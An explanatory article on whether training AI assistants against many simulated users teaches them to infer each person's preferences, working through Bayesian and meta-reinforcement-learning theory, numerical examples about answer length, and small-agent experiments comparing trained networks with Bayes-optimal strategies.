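# Does training on many simulated users teach an AI system to infer individual preferences?

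## How an assistant is trained on simulated users, and what would count as inference

Training on simulated users is meant to prepare an AI assistant for people whose preferences it cannot know in advance. A simulated user is a program, often a prompted language model, that plays a person with a hidden goal or preference and answers or scores the assistant. Developers use them because long conversations with real people are scarce as training data, and because real people seldom spell out what they want. They hope that an assistant trained with thousands of simulated users will learn the general skill of working out a new person's preferences from a few exchanges. But training rewards high scores, and there are easier ways to score well, such as giving everyone what most users like.

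Answer length is a convenient running example, since some people want two sentences and others want the reasoning laid out. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants remember such preferences, includes verbosity. It links a preference for detailed replies to how much a person enjoys thinking, and it cites an experiment with a working voice assistant in which no reply style did best overall.

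### One training episode

In the running case an episode goes like this:

1. The training program draws one user from the training population, the set of simulated users available for training. This one prefers detailed answers, and nothing tells the assistant so.
2. The assistant receives some evidence. The user picks the longer of two sample replies, say, or asks for a step that the last answer skipped.
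3. The assistant answers the user's next question, at whatever length it settles on.
4. A scorer that knows the hidden preference grades the answer.
5. An optimisation algorithm nudges the network's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The program then clears the conversation and draws another user.

*PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version of this loop from Amazon. Its library holds 128 training personas, four for each of 32 hidden preferences. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, plays the user for up to eight rounds. The same model, which is shown the hidden preference, then grades the whole dialogue from 0 to 1, and that grade is the reward. The assistant, a small Qwen model, holds several conversations with the same persona and opening line, and the algorithm reinforces what the assistant did in the conversations that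 scored above the group's average. One persona is a 20-year-old design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She wants someone to listen, and if the assistant offers advice straight away, she gives shorter answers and withdraws.

The grade in step 4 is a weak point. An outside judge's grades may correlate poorly with the user's own opinion, as *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) points out, and a real user who gets an incomplete answer may rephrase the question instead of complaining.

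Some versions of the loop use no conversation. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) draws a simulated user, shows the model a few of that user's choices between pairs of answers, and adjusts the model's weights according to how well it predicts other choices that it was not shown.

### Learning at two speeds

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions, receives scores and shifts towards the actions that scored well. If it trained with a single user, it would learn only that user's taste. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent with memory on many tasks (here, each user is a task) so that it learns to adapt within a single task.

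*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes two nested loops. The slow outer loop changes the weights over a great many tasks. The fast inner loop runs within one task and, in the memory-based designs relevant here, changes only what the agent carries in memory. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so the agent can adjust to a new person only through its memory. For a language model, that memory is the conversation so far and the activations the network computes from it.

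Assistants lack a signal available to the standard meta-RL agent, which observes its last reward at every step in Beck and colleagues' formal setting. Wang and colleagues' assistant never sees the judge's grade during a conversation, so it has to gauge the user's satisfaction from their words.

### Prior, posterior and belief state

Suppose 80 of every 100 training users want short answers and 20 want detailed ones. Based on the training population, a new user has a 20 per cent chance of wanting detail. This is the prior, the probability before any evidence from the user.

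Now the user picks the longer of two sample replies. Suppose users who want detail do this four times in five, and users who want brevity one time in five. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed choice, then rescales the results to add up to one. For detail that gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and for brevity 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The posterior, which is the probability that the user wants detail given this choice, is therefore 50 per cent. A second choice of the longer reply raises it to 80 per cent, and a third to 94 per cent.

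The assistant can now forget the individual choices and keep only the percentage. A summary of past evidence that is enough to choose the best next action is a belief state, and in meta-RL the posterior over tasks is one. For conversations, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, apply the same rule, which in simplified notation is

$$p_{\text{new}}(u) \propto L(u) \times p_{\text{old}}(u).$$

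Here $p_{\text{old}}(u)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(u)$ are the probabilities that the user is of type $u$ before and after their latest reply. The factor $L(u)$ is the probability that a user of that type would have given this reply, given the conversation so far and the assistant's last message. The last message is included because a reply like "thanks, that's plenty" is different evidence about the user's type if the assistant wrote two sentences than if it wrote two pages.

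Nobody can write down $L(u)$ for real conversation. Amortized inference avoids this problem by training a network once, so that a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network) approximates a posterior that would otherwise need a fresh computation for each case. In *Simulation-Based Inference*, Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a thrown ball. A simulator turns a throwing angle into a distance, with some wind and measurement error. They draw 1,000 angles from a prior, simulate a throw for each, and train a network to turn a distance into a distribution over angles. For 13 metres the distribution has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there. Each further distance takes one forward pass. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) explains that the name comes from accounting, because the large amount of computation used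 in training is spread over all the later uses.

An assistant might end up in the same position, with the preference in place of the angle and the conversation in place of the distance. The analogy is imperfect, because Deistler and colleagues train their network to output a posterior, while the assistant is trained only to score well. But Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that such training pushes a network with memory towards Bayesian behaviour, because the training samples arrive in the proportions that Bayes' rule prescribes. In the running example, about 32 of every 100 episodes open with a long choice, and in 16 of those the user wants detail. A network that learns what scores well after a long choice therefore learns to act on that 50 per cent chance without applying Bayes' rule.

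### Four strategies the assistant might end up with

Some quite different strategies look the same when there are only two kinds of user, so the case needs more detail. Suppose the 80 training users who wanted brief replies wanted about 50 words, while 12 of the other 20 wanted about 200 and 8 wanted about 600. Most of the training users who wrote in formal, complete sentences wanted 600. A new user, Ruth, writes formally and wants about 300 words, a length that no training user wanted. She chooses between sample replies during the conversation.

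| Strategy | First answer to Ruth | After a dozen of her choices |
|---|---|---|
| Population-average policy | 50 words | 50 words |
| Group-average policy | 600 words | 600 words |
| Matching to a training user | 600 words | 200 words |
| Individual inference | 600 words | about 300 words |

A population-average policy does what scores best across the training population and ignores evidence about the current user. It fails Ruth but satisfies 80 of the 100 training users. In the two-type version of the case, an assistant that updates perfectly on three choices satisfies about 90 per cent, so learning to infer brings only a modest gain of about ten points. Wan and colleagues argue that training on lopsided populations tends to settle on what suits the majority. Language models can also start out this way. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that,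 in a flight-booking task with simulated travellers, models without special training often assumed that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

The best average depends on how errors are scored. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best single length for these 100 users is 112 words, which suits none of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the usual method of learning from pooled comparisons follows a voting rule called Borda count, which ranks each option by its average probability of beating the others.

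A group-average policy uses a surface cue, such as age or tone, to identify the type of user, then does what suits that type on average. How well it identifies the type depends on the cue and the model. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that when users stated outright that they were Black, GPT-5.2 registered it in 99.3 per cent of cases and OLMo-2 in 65.1 per cent. With indirect cues, OLMo-2 took nearly every user to be White. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that stereotyped content in a conversation shifted the models' internal representation of the user's group, even though the models almost never named that group when asked directly.

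Training set-ups can accidentally encourage this strategy. Wang and colleagues' assistant sees the persona as well as the dialogue. The design student's scenario is not among the fields they list as hidden, and it already mentions that she wants space to talk "rather than another list of things to do better". An assistant could earn a good grade by using only that line, whatever she replied. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) describes the general failure, in which a learner can ignore evidence specific to the task because the input is enough to solve every training task. The standard remedy is to break the link between the input and the correct answer. *APM* (2026), a benchmark for personal style, assigns preferences to user attributes at random, so ordinary associations between kinds of people and tastes don't help an assistant predict them.

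An assistant that matches Ruth to a training user does use her choices to work out which remembered user she resembles, and it then serves that user's preferences. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact form of this matching for a simple prediction problem. The prediction is a sum of the training tasks, weighted by how well each explains the examples so far. Ruth's preferred 300 words is nearer to 200 than to 600, so her choices move the assistant to 200, which is wrong, and further choices only increase its confidence in that answer.

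Individual inference means estimating Ruth's preferences from her evidence, using a method that also works for users unlike those in training. Its counterpart in the work of Raventós and colleagues is ridge regression, which can return any value, not only those seen in training.

### Why "inference or averages" is the wrong choice

A Bayesian agent also averages, weighting each hypothesis's prediction by that hypothesis's probability. Ortega and colleagues warn against reading this as a static average, because the weights change with the data. In the two-type case, the agent begins with short answers, as the population-average policy does. After the user chooses a long answer once, the agent has no reason to favour either length, and after a second long choice it switches to long answers. Tests that covered only first answers, or only users with majority tastes, would not distinguish the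 agent from the population-average policy.

The same holds for group cues. Ruth's formal tone is real evidence, so an assistant capable of individual inference should also start her at 600 words. The group-average policy is flawed because nothing she does afterwards changes its answer.

Matching comes even closer, because it is Bayesian inference with a prior that contains only the training users. When the training population is a finite list, the Bayes-optimal agent (the one that updates by Bayes' rule and earns the highest expected reward over that population) is a matcher. So an assistant can be perfectly Bayesian about its training population and still never find Ruth's 300 words.

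### A working definition

From here on, an assistant counts as inferring individual preferences if it meets three conditions:

1. Its behaviour changes with this user's evidence roughly as the posterior does.
2. This also happens for held-out users, whose preferences were not in the training population.
3. The change depends on an internal estimate of the user's preferences.

The word "roughly" is there because people would fail a stricter test. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) asked volunteers to find a hidden target from a cloud of dots, and measured how much they relied on the dots, from 0 (prior only) to 1 (dots only). The volunteers relied on the noisier clouds far more than an ideal observer would. A wrong-user control is a simple way to check whether the evidence matters to an assistant at all. The assistant is given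 another user's history, and the evaluator checks whether its performance falls.

Held-out tests vary in strictness. Wang and colleagues evaluate on 100 unseen personas but do not say that the hidden preferences are new, so an assistant might pass by sorting each persona into one of 32 familiar types. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a harder test, in which an assistant in the building game Minecraft helps real players build houses it never met in training, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too tall, the player breaks a single block, and the assistant removes the rest of the excess.

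An internal estimate is a separate requirement because a system can behave well without one. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* that different beliefs can lead to the same choice. A correct recommendation therefore does not establish a correct belief. Kiryakova and colleagues raise the possibility of a look-up table, with a stock response for each familiar combination of prior and evidence, which would look near-optimal until an unfamiliar combination appeared. Researchers can look for the estimate by training a probe, a small model that reads a quantity from a network's activations. They can then test whether the network uses the estimate by patching, which means replacing some activations with others and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

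Someone could accept the conditions on behaviour and on held-out users but dispute the condition on internal estimates. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, grant that many accounts of belief require no internal representation, and decision theorists have long derived an agent's beliefs from its preferences alone. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models for the practical reason that the behavioural evidence is thinner than it is for people and the internals can be inspected. *Are we really Bayesian?* describes an ongoing debate about whether people compute with explicit priors and likelihoods, yet people readily say that a good waiter works out what a customer wants.

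The best argument for requiring an internal estimate of the user is that an assistant that bases its answers on one should, unlike a look-up table, cope with kinds of evidence that no one thought to test. A critic can reply that this is only a prediction about behaviour, which more behavioural tests could check. On the critic's view, the internal estimate is unnecessary, and what counts as inference depends only on how the assistant treats unusual users and unfamiliar kinds of evidence.

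## Theory: what the training objective rewards

No step in training requires the system to estimate what the user is like, so it will learn to do this only if it helps it score well. Ortega and colleagues worked out when it helps. Their argument is easiest to follow for a network that only predicts what the user will do next, but it extends to an assistant that acts and earns reward.

This section uses the example of a training population in which 70 per cent of users want short answers and 30 per cent want detailed ones. Conversations contain small cues, such as a follow-up question or a curt "thanks". Each cue points to the user's preference 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

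### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

Let $\theta$ be a user's hidden preference and $h$ the history, meaning everything the network has observed of this user so far. The network assigns a probability $q(x \mid h)$ to each possible next observation $x$. When the next observation arrives, the network's penalty is the log-loss, $-\log q(x \mid h)$. The penalty is zero if the network assigned that observation probability 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

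Now collect all the training episodes that share a history $h$. The network cannot tell them apart, so it has to make the same forecast in each. If $p(x \mid h)$ is the share of these episodes in which $x$ comes next, the average penalty is

$$-\sum_x p(x \mid h)\log q(x \mid h) = -\sum_x p(x \mid h)\log p(x \mid h) + \sum_x p(x \mid h)\log\frac{p(x \mid h)}{q(x \mid h)}.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the true frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast equals the true frequencies, so the best forecast reproduces them exactly.

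The hidden preference enters through those frequencies. Among the episodes with history $h$, the share whose user has preference $\theta$ is the posterior $p(\theta \mid h)$. Such a user produces $x$ with probability $p(x \mid \theta, h)$. Adding up over all preferences gives

$$q^*(x \mid h) = \int p(x \mid \theta, h)\, p(\theta \mid h)\, d\theta.$$

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive: each kind of user's behaviour, weighted by how probable that kind of user now is.

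In 460 of 1,000 episodes of the running example, the first cue points to "detailed". Of these episodes, 180 come from users who want detail and 280 from users who don't. The second cue also points to "detailed" in 220 of the 460. So after one such cue, predicting another with probability 220/460, or 0.48, gives the lowest log-loss. Bayes' rule gives the same number, since the posterior for "detailed" is 0.39 and 0.39 × 0.6 + 0.61 × 0.4 = 0.48.

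Such a predictor incurs little extra log-loss on an unusual user. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) give the standard bound in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. Over a conversation of any length, the predictor's total log-loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the user's preference from the start by at most $\log_2(1/p(\theta))$ bits, where $p(\theta)$ is the prior probability of that preference. The bound is 1.7 bits for the 30 per cent of users who want detail and about 10 bits for a one-in-a-thousand user. If the prior probability is zero, there is no bound.

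The result is about the network's outputs. To produce the right forecast, the network's memory must hold enough information, and here a count of each kind of cue would be enough. But Ortega and colleagues point out that training doesn't force the network to keep the smallest sufficient summary, and that runs from different random starting points can produce different internal mechanisms. A language model that can reread the whole conversation already has the information it needs, whether or not it condenses that information into a belief.

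### The same result in simulators and in language models

In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) turned the argument into a practical tool, the prior-data fitted network. They repeatedly draw a small dataset from a prior, hide some of the labels and train the network to predict them from the rest of the data. They prove that the training loss equals the average cross-entropy between the exact posterior predictive distribution and the network's forecast, so lowering the loss brings the forecast closer to that distribution. On problems with a known exact posterior, the network's forecast was almost indistinguishable from it. On a harder problem with no known exact solution, the network approximated the posterior better than two standard methods and was more than 200 times faster.

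Their method needs only samples from the prior, which simulated users can supply. If each dataset is a simulated user and the hidden labels are that user's choices between answers, the procedure is close to FSPO, described earlier, which trains a model to predict a user's remaining choices after seeing a few.

Something similar can happen without deliberate training on separate tasks. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that a document tends to stay on one subject and in one format. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer this hidden "concept" from the earlier words. Given a prompt made of examples, the same model can infer what the examples have in common. Xie and colleagues prove that its predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows, if each example provides enough evidence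 for the true concept over the alternatives to outweigh the error introduced by the unnatural joins between examples. They also assume that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the true concept is in that distribution.

A language model starts training on simulated users with a prior it learned from text. Genewein and colleagues note that fine-tuning changes this prior and can overfit it to a narrow set of tasks.

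### From predictions to actions

An assistant has to choose an answer as well as predict. Suppose that answer $a$ earns reward $r(a, \theta)$ from a user with preference $\theta$. The same grouping of episodes works again. Across all the episodes with history $h$, the assistant must use one policy, and its average reward is highest when it picks

$$a^*(h) = \arg\max_a \int r(a, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid h)\, d\theta.$$

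*Everything Is Prediction* (Polson, Sokolov and Soyer, 2026) gives this rule in terms of expected utility. The weights still come from the posterior, but they now apply to reward.

This covers a single answer. Over several turns, an action also affects what the assistant will learn, because a question or a trial answer draws out new evidence. Beck and colleagues describe the standard solution, which is to treat the agent's current belief as part of its situation. An action's value then depends on both the reward it brings now and the belief it leads to. The policy that maximises total reward in this enlarged problem is Bayes-optimal, and if every step counts towards the score, the objective is exactly that of meta-RL.

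Training by imitation gives a different result from training by reward. Ortega and colleagues consider an agent that learns by log-loss to copy an expert who knows each user's preference. The best such agent samples its action from the posterior, which is called Thompson sampling. After one "detailed" cue, it would write a detailed answer 39 per cent of the time and satisfy the user in 52 per cent of cases. An agent trained by reward would always answer briefly after the same cue and satisfy the user in 61 per cent of cases. So an assistant fine-tuned on ideal replies may choose at random between the replies that different types of user prefer, while one trained on scores would always choose the reply most likely to satisfy the user.

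A model trained only on an expert's transcripts may also mistake its own guesses for evidence about the user. The expert knew what the user wanted, so a detailed answer in those transcripts is evidence that the user wants detail. If the model writes one detailed answer by chance, it may treat that answer as the same kind of evidence and keep writing detailed ones. Genewein and colleagues call this a causal delusion. Ortega and colleagues avoid it by letting the agent choose its own actions during training and updating the posterior only on the observations that follow.

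### When inference looks like averaging

An assistant that earns 1 for an answer of the right kind and 0 otherwise should answer briefly when it has no evidence about the user, and it will be right 70 per cent of the time. One cue pointing to "detailed" raises the posterior for "detailed" from 0.30 to 0.39, and a second raises it to 0.49. Although both cues suggest that this user wants detail, the Bayes-optimal assistant still answers briefly, as the population-average policy does. It switches to detailed answers only after a third such cue, when the posterior reaches 0.59.

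Even then, the gain is small. Three cues all point to "detailed" in about 110 of every 1,000 conversations. The user wants detail in 65 of those and doesn't in the other 45, so switching to a detailed answer gets 20 more conversations right and raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.72. Ten such cues would raise it to 0.78. A single cue that is right 80 per cent of the time raises it to 0.80, and beating that takes thirteen of the weaker cues.

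So when evidence is weak, training rewards inference only two percentage points more than averaging. This small gap is also hard for an evaluator to detect. If both policies answered the same simulated users after three cues, the expected difference in their scores would reach two standard errors only after about 1,100 conversations. Comparing the policies only on conversations in which all three cues agree would be far more efficient, because the policies differ only in those conversations.

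A right-or-wrong reward also does little to shape the belief behind the answer. An assistant that always gets three cues can match the Bayes-optimal agent's score with the rule "write at length if all three favour it", without computing the probability of 0.59. Log-loss would penalise a wrong probability even when it led to the right answer, but this reward is the same whether the belief is 0.51 or 0.99.

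Developers can make inference more visible by changing the score. Suppose a short answer to someone who wants detail is penalized twice as heavily as the opposite mistake. Then a detailed answer is best whenever the posterior probability that the user wants detail is above one third, and the assistant switches after the first cue. Or suppose the two kinds of user want 100 and 400 words, and the penalty is the square of the error in length. The best length is then the posterior average, which is 190 words with no cues, 217 after one, 247 after two and 277 after three. Because every cue changes the best length under this penalty, an assistant that ignored the cues would be easy to spot.

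### When a question is worth asking

Instead of waiting for cues, the assistant could ask. Suppose the reply to its question is right 80 per cent of the time, because people misjudge what they want or the question is vague. Asking at the start raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, so the question is worth asking only if it costs the user less than 0.10, where 1 is the value of getting the answer right. The value changes as the evidence comes in:

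| Cues so far | Probability the user wants detail | Accuracy without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two for "short" | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 |
| One for "short" | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| One for "detailed" | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Two for "detailed" | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Three for "detailed" | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

After two cues for "short", the question has no value because neither reply would change what the assistant does next. After two cues for "detailed", it is worth almost three times as much as at the start. At that point, an assistant that infers individual preferences still answers exactly like one that averages over users, but it should be much more likely to ask the question. Testing when an assistant asks can therefore reveal a difference that its answers don't show. An assistant that asks everyone the same question at the same point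 may have learned only that asking helps on average.

The value of a question also depends on the length of the conversation. If the preference applies to five answers and no other evidence will arrive, a question at the start is worth 0.50. Beck and colleagues write that, in general, more remaining time justifies more exploration, but only uncertainty that affects future reward is worth reducing. In their example, a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen should look for the ingredients and ignore the decorations on the wall.

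Learning to ask is harder than these calculations suggest. An assistant that asks but has not yet learned to use the reply scores 0.70 minus the penalty for asking, so training pushes it to stop. Once it stops, it gets no replies to learn from, so training may never discover a question that the best policy would include. Beck and colleagues describe this circularity as a general weakness of training exploration by reward alone. In their example, a robot is rewarded for finding ingredients only if it can already cook, but it can't learn to cook until it has found them.

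### Four conditions, and what is learned without them

Training rewards inference only if the evidence and the reward come from the same user. If the program graded every answer by the taste of another user drawn at random, the history would not help predict the grade, and the best policy would be to answer for the population average. Partial mixing also weakens the incentive to infer. With one cue that is 80 per cent reliable, grading one episode in five by a random user's taste halves the gain from inference, from 0.10 to 0.05. At two in five, ignoring the cue becomes the better policy. If the grades instead reflect the judge's own taste, the assistant learns that taste and applies it to every user.

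Users must also disagree about the best action, because if they all want the same thing, one fixed answer gets the highest score. Xie and colleagues found a similar effect in a small synthetic language built from five hidden concepts. When they trained a model on only one of the five, giving it more examples in the prompt no longer helped. The disagreement has to concern something the score measures. If users differ in their sense of humour but the score depends only on length, training does not reward the assistant for learning what they find funny. Beck and colleagues make the general point that an agent needs to identify only those differences between tasks that change the best policy.

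The third condition is that the evidence is informative. If a cue is equally likely from both kinds of user, the posterior stays at 0.30 and the assistant learns to answer briefly. If the only informative evidence is a surface cue, the best policy is to answer according to the group's average preference. Ortega and colleagues stress that training works because it hides which task the network is facing. A scenario like the design student's reveals the preference, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it.

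Finally, the assistant needs memory. If it could see only the latest cue, its posterior would never exceed 0.39, so it would answer everyone briefly and score 0.70 however long the conversation ran. Keeping a count of the cues would fix this, because their order does not matter here. Where order does matter, the number of histories to tell apart can grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. An assistant that loses early messages from its context has a milder form of the same problem, because it can base its posterior only on the messages that remain.

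### What a trained network may fail to reach

Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Genewein and colleagues call the gap between the trained system and the exact Bayesian predictor the amortization gap, and attribute it to limited capacity, limited training data and imperfect optimisation. It can almost vanish on small problems but be wide on larger ones. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found that agents trained on small problems were virtually indistinguishable from the optimum. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports that RL², an early memory-based method, was Bayes-optimal on simple choices between slot machines but did very poorly on simulated walking and robot manipulation, where it improved slightly at the start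 of training and then hardly at all.

Capacity matters in a similar way. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with the exact Bayes estimator for mixtures of two, five and ten possible sources, and finds the two very close. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that the approximation gets harder as the number of components and dimensions grows. Thousands of simulated users who differ in many respects involve many components and many dimensions, which makes the approximation difficult.

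A model's loss can be a poor guide to how well it learns from examples in its prompt. In Xie and colleagues' synthetic language, a 12-layer transformer had a slightly lower validation loss than an LSTM, an older recurrent design (1.33 against 1.35), but was much less accurate at this kind of learning (81 per cent against 96).

We can check whether a system is Bayesian without knowing the exact posterior. A Bayesian's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by their probabilities. In the running example, the next cue will move the posterior from 0.30 to either 0.39, with probability 0.46, or 0.22, with probability 0.54, and the weighted average is still 0.30. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Falck and others that tested large language models for a property of this kind and found systematic violations. They reply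 that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum. This is fair, but it also means that the theory alone cannot establish that any particular assistant is Bayesian.

Users outside the training population pose a separate problem that better optimisation does not solve. A preference with a prior probability of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the user does. The training loss never covers such users, so it does not constrain how the network treats them. Xie and colleagues' model failed on prompts from five concepts absent from its training. Genewein and colleagues describe networks trained on sequences of 256 steps and tested on sequences of 1,024. The exact Bayesian method still performed perfectly on the longer sequences, while LSTMs got somewhat worse and transformers failed badly, although the best LSTMs and transformers had matched the exact method at 256 steps. In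 such cases the network's design determines what happens, which could in principle help as well as hurt, since a network that happens to interpolate might give Ruth her 300 words.

Ortega and colleagues suggest giving agents trained in an imperfect simulator some protection by drawing tasks more often if the agent does badly on them, so that it learns to be cautious. This changes how often each simulated user appears in training, but it does not add users the simulator leaves out.

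### Preferences that behaviour cannot identify

Some uncertainty would remain even with a perfect network and an endless conversation. If two preferences lead a user to behave identically in every situation the assistant observes, that behaviour is no evidence for one over the other. Their relative probability stays the same as in the prior, which comes from the training population.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much ambiguity about the reward function remains with different kinds of data. It considers the ambiguity harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Suppose one user picks long replies for the reasoning and another picks them for the worked examples, and every long reply on offer has both. The assistant cannot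 tell these users apart, but it doesn't need to as long as it keeps writing long replies with both. The ambiguity matters when space is short and the assistant has to leave one out. Offering a choice between reasoning without examples and examples without reasoning would show which one each user prefers.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that any behaviour is compatible with any preference, given a suitable "planner", the process that turns preferences into actions, mistakes included. Someone who keeps choosing long answers may want them and choose well, or may want short ones and choose badly every time. Observing the person in more situations doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't either, because a planner that always makes the best choice for one preference is about as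 simple as a planner that always makes the worst choice for the opposite preference.

The running example relies on an assumption of this kind, that each cue points the right way 60 per cent of the time. If the figure were 40 per cent, the three cues that raised the posterior to 0.59 would have lowered it to 0.11. The conversation contains no evidence about which figure is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer each other's wishes every day and often agree about when someone is being irrational. They conclude that people share assumptions about how wants lead to actions, and that a machine would need such assumptions too, because it cannot derive them from observation alone.

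When an assistant is trained on simulated users, the simulator supplies the assumptions about how preferences lead to behavior. Whoever writes the program or the prompt decides how a person who wants detail behaves, and the assistant learns to infer preferences from that behavior. Within the simulation, this removes the ambiguity between a user's preferences and their planner, the process that turns preferences into behavior. With real people, the assistant's inferences are only as good as the simulator's assumptions. Suppose simulated users always ask for more when an answer is too short, but a real person goes quiet instead. An assistant that is Bayes-optimal for the simulation will take the silence as a sign that the answer was long enough.

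## Experiments on small agents whose best strategy is known

For some small problems, researchers can calculate the best possible strategy exactly and check whether training finds it. Mikulik and colleagues did this with guessing games and slot machines. Their tasks involve no language or users, but as in the running example, something hidden changes from one episode to the next, and the agent has to work it out from evidence within the episode.

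### Behaviour on 14 small tasks

In ten of the tasks, the network makes predictions. In the simplest, the program draws a coin's bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the network gives a probability of heads before each of 20 flips. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the optimal forecast is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, so after heads, tails, heads it is 3/5. Other versions use a different prior, or replace the coin with a three-way draw, a bell curve with an unknown mean or a waiting time with an unknown rate.

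These tasks strongly reward inference. A forecaster that ignored the flips and always answered 50 per cent would have a log-loss of 20 bits per episode, while the optimal forecaster averages about 16.1.

In the other four tasks, the agent has 20 pulls on two slot machines with unknown payouts, a problem known as a two-armed bandit. It must weigh pulling the machine that has paid best so far against learning more about the other. The optimal player gives each machine a score, called the Gittins index, that combines its expected payout with the value of learning more about it. The player then pulls the machine with the higher score.

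Every agent was an LSTM, with 32 units per layer for the prediction tasks and 256 for the bandits. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten agents per task from different random starting points and compared each with the optimum over 500 episodes. For predictions, they added up the KL divergence between the agent's forecast and the optimal one at each step. For bandits, they measured the gap in reward instead of comparing individual pulls, because equally good policies can pull different arms.

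The trained agents behaved almost exactly like the optimal ones. The ten runs differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. Agents trained on 20-step episodes stayed close to the optimum when tested for 30 steps. The agents needed memory, and performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced the LSTM with a network that saw only the last few steps. Widening that window to the whole episode almost closed the gap on some tasks, but on others, widening it beyond some point didn't help.

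### Comparing the internal states

Matching behaviour does not show how the network produces it, so Mikulik and colleagues treated the agent and the optimal player as state machines. A state machine in state $s$ that receives input $x$ produces output $f(x,s)$ and moves to state $g(x,s)$. For the coin task, the optimal machine's state is the number of heads and the number of tails.

Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if there is a translation $\phi$ from $N$'s states to $M$'s states that satisfies

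$$\phi(g_N(x,s)) = g_M(x,\phi(s)), \qquad f_N(x,s) = f_M(x,\phi(s)).$$

If the first equation holds, updating and then translating gives the same result as translating and then updating. If the second holds, the two machines give the same output. The machines count as computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

A machine that stores only the counts of heads and tails can simulate one that stores every coin flip in order, because any sequence can be converted into counts. The reverse fails because two heads and one tail could have come from three different sequences. Testing both directions therefore shows whether an agent's memory holds only the belief state or also details that don't matter.

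With real networks the match can only be approximate. The researchers compressed each LSTM's state to the same number of dimensions as the optimal state (two to four), which kept 88 to 97 per cent of the variation. They trained a small network to translate in each direction between the compressed state and the optimal state, and tested it on new episodes. One score measured the error in the translated state, and the other measured how much the output changed when the receiving machine continued from that state.

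The optimal machine simulated the trained agents very well on both scores. When the trained agents simulated the optimal machine, outputs sometimes differed noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the agents had kept irrelevant detail, so that an LSTM ended up in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, although the optimal forecast is the same. Training did not penalise keeping this detail. By the working definition used here, the agents still have an internal estimate, but it is mixed with other information.

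The state score can mislead when used alone. On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks scored well, often about as well as trained ones. A large random network tends to map each history to a distinct state, and a flexible translator can then recover the counts from that state, even though the network has learned nothing about how to use the history. Similarly, when a probe predicts a user's preference from a language model's activations, the probe may be doing the inference itself.

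### Adding a prediction objective

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different training signal would produce a cleaner belief state. They compared two kinds of agent with the same layer sizes. Both pass observations through a recurrent network and then a narrow layer, the bottleneck, before choosing an action. In the standard agent, reward trains the whole network. In the other, reward trains only the part that chooses actions, while the recurrent network and the bottleneck learn by predicting the next observation and reward, with a penalty on large changes in the bottleneck's state from one step to the next.

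The six families of task include bandits whose payouts change over time, a cart that must find a hidden goal, and the Tiger problem. In the Tiger problem, one of two doors hides a treasure worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger that deducts 100. The agent loses one point each time it listens for the tiger, and the report it hears gives the correct side 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Opening a door at least breaks even on average only if the agent is about 91 per cent sure or more that the treasure is behind it, which takes at least two agreeing reports at 80 per cent accuracy, or three at 70 per cent. In the hardest version, the tiger has a 10 per cent chance of changing doors at each step.

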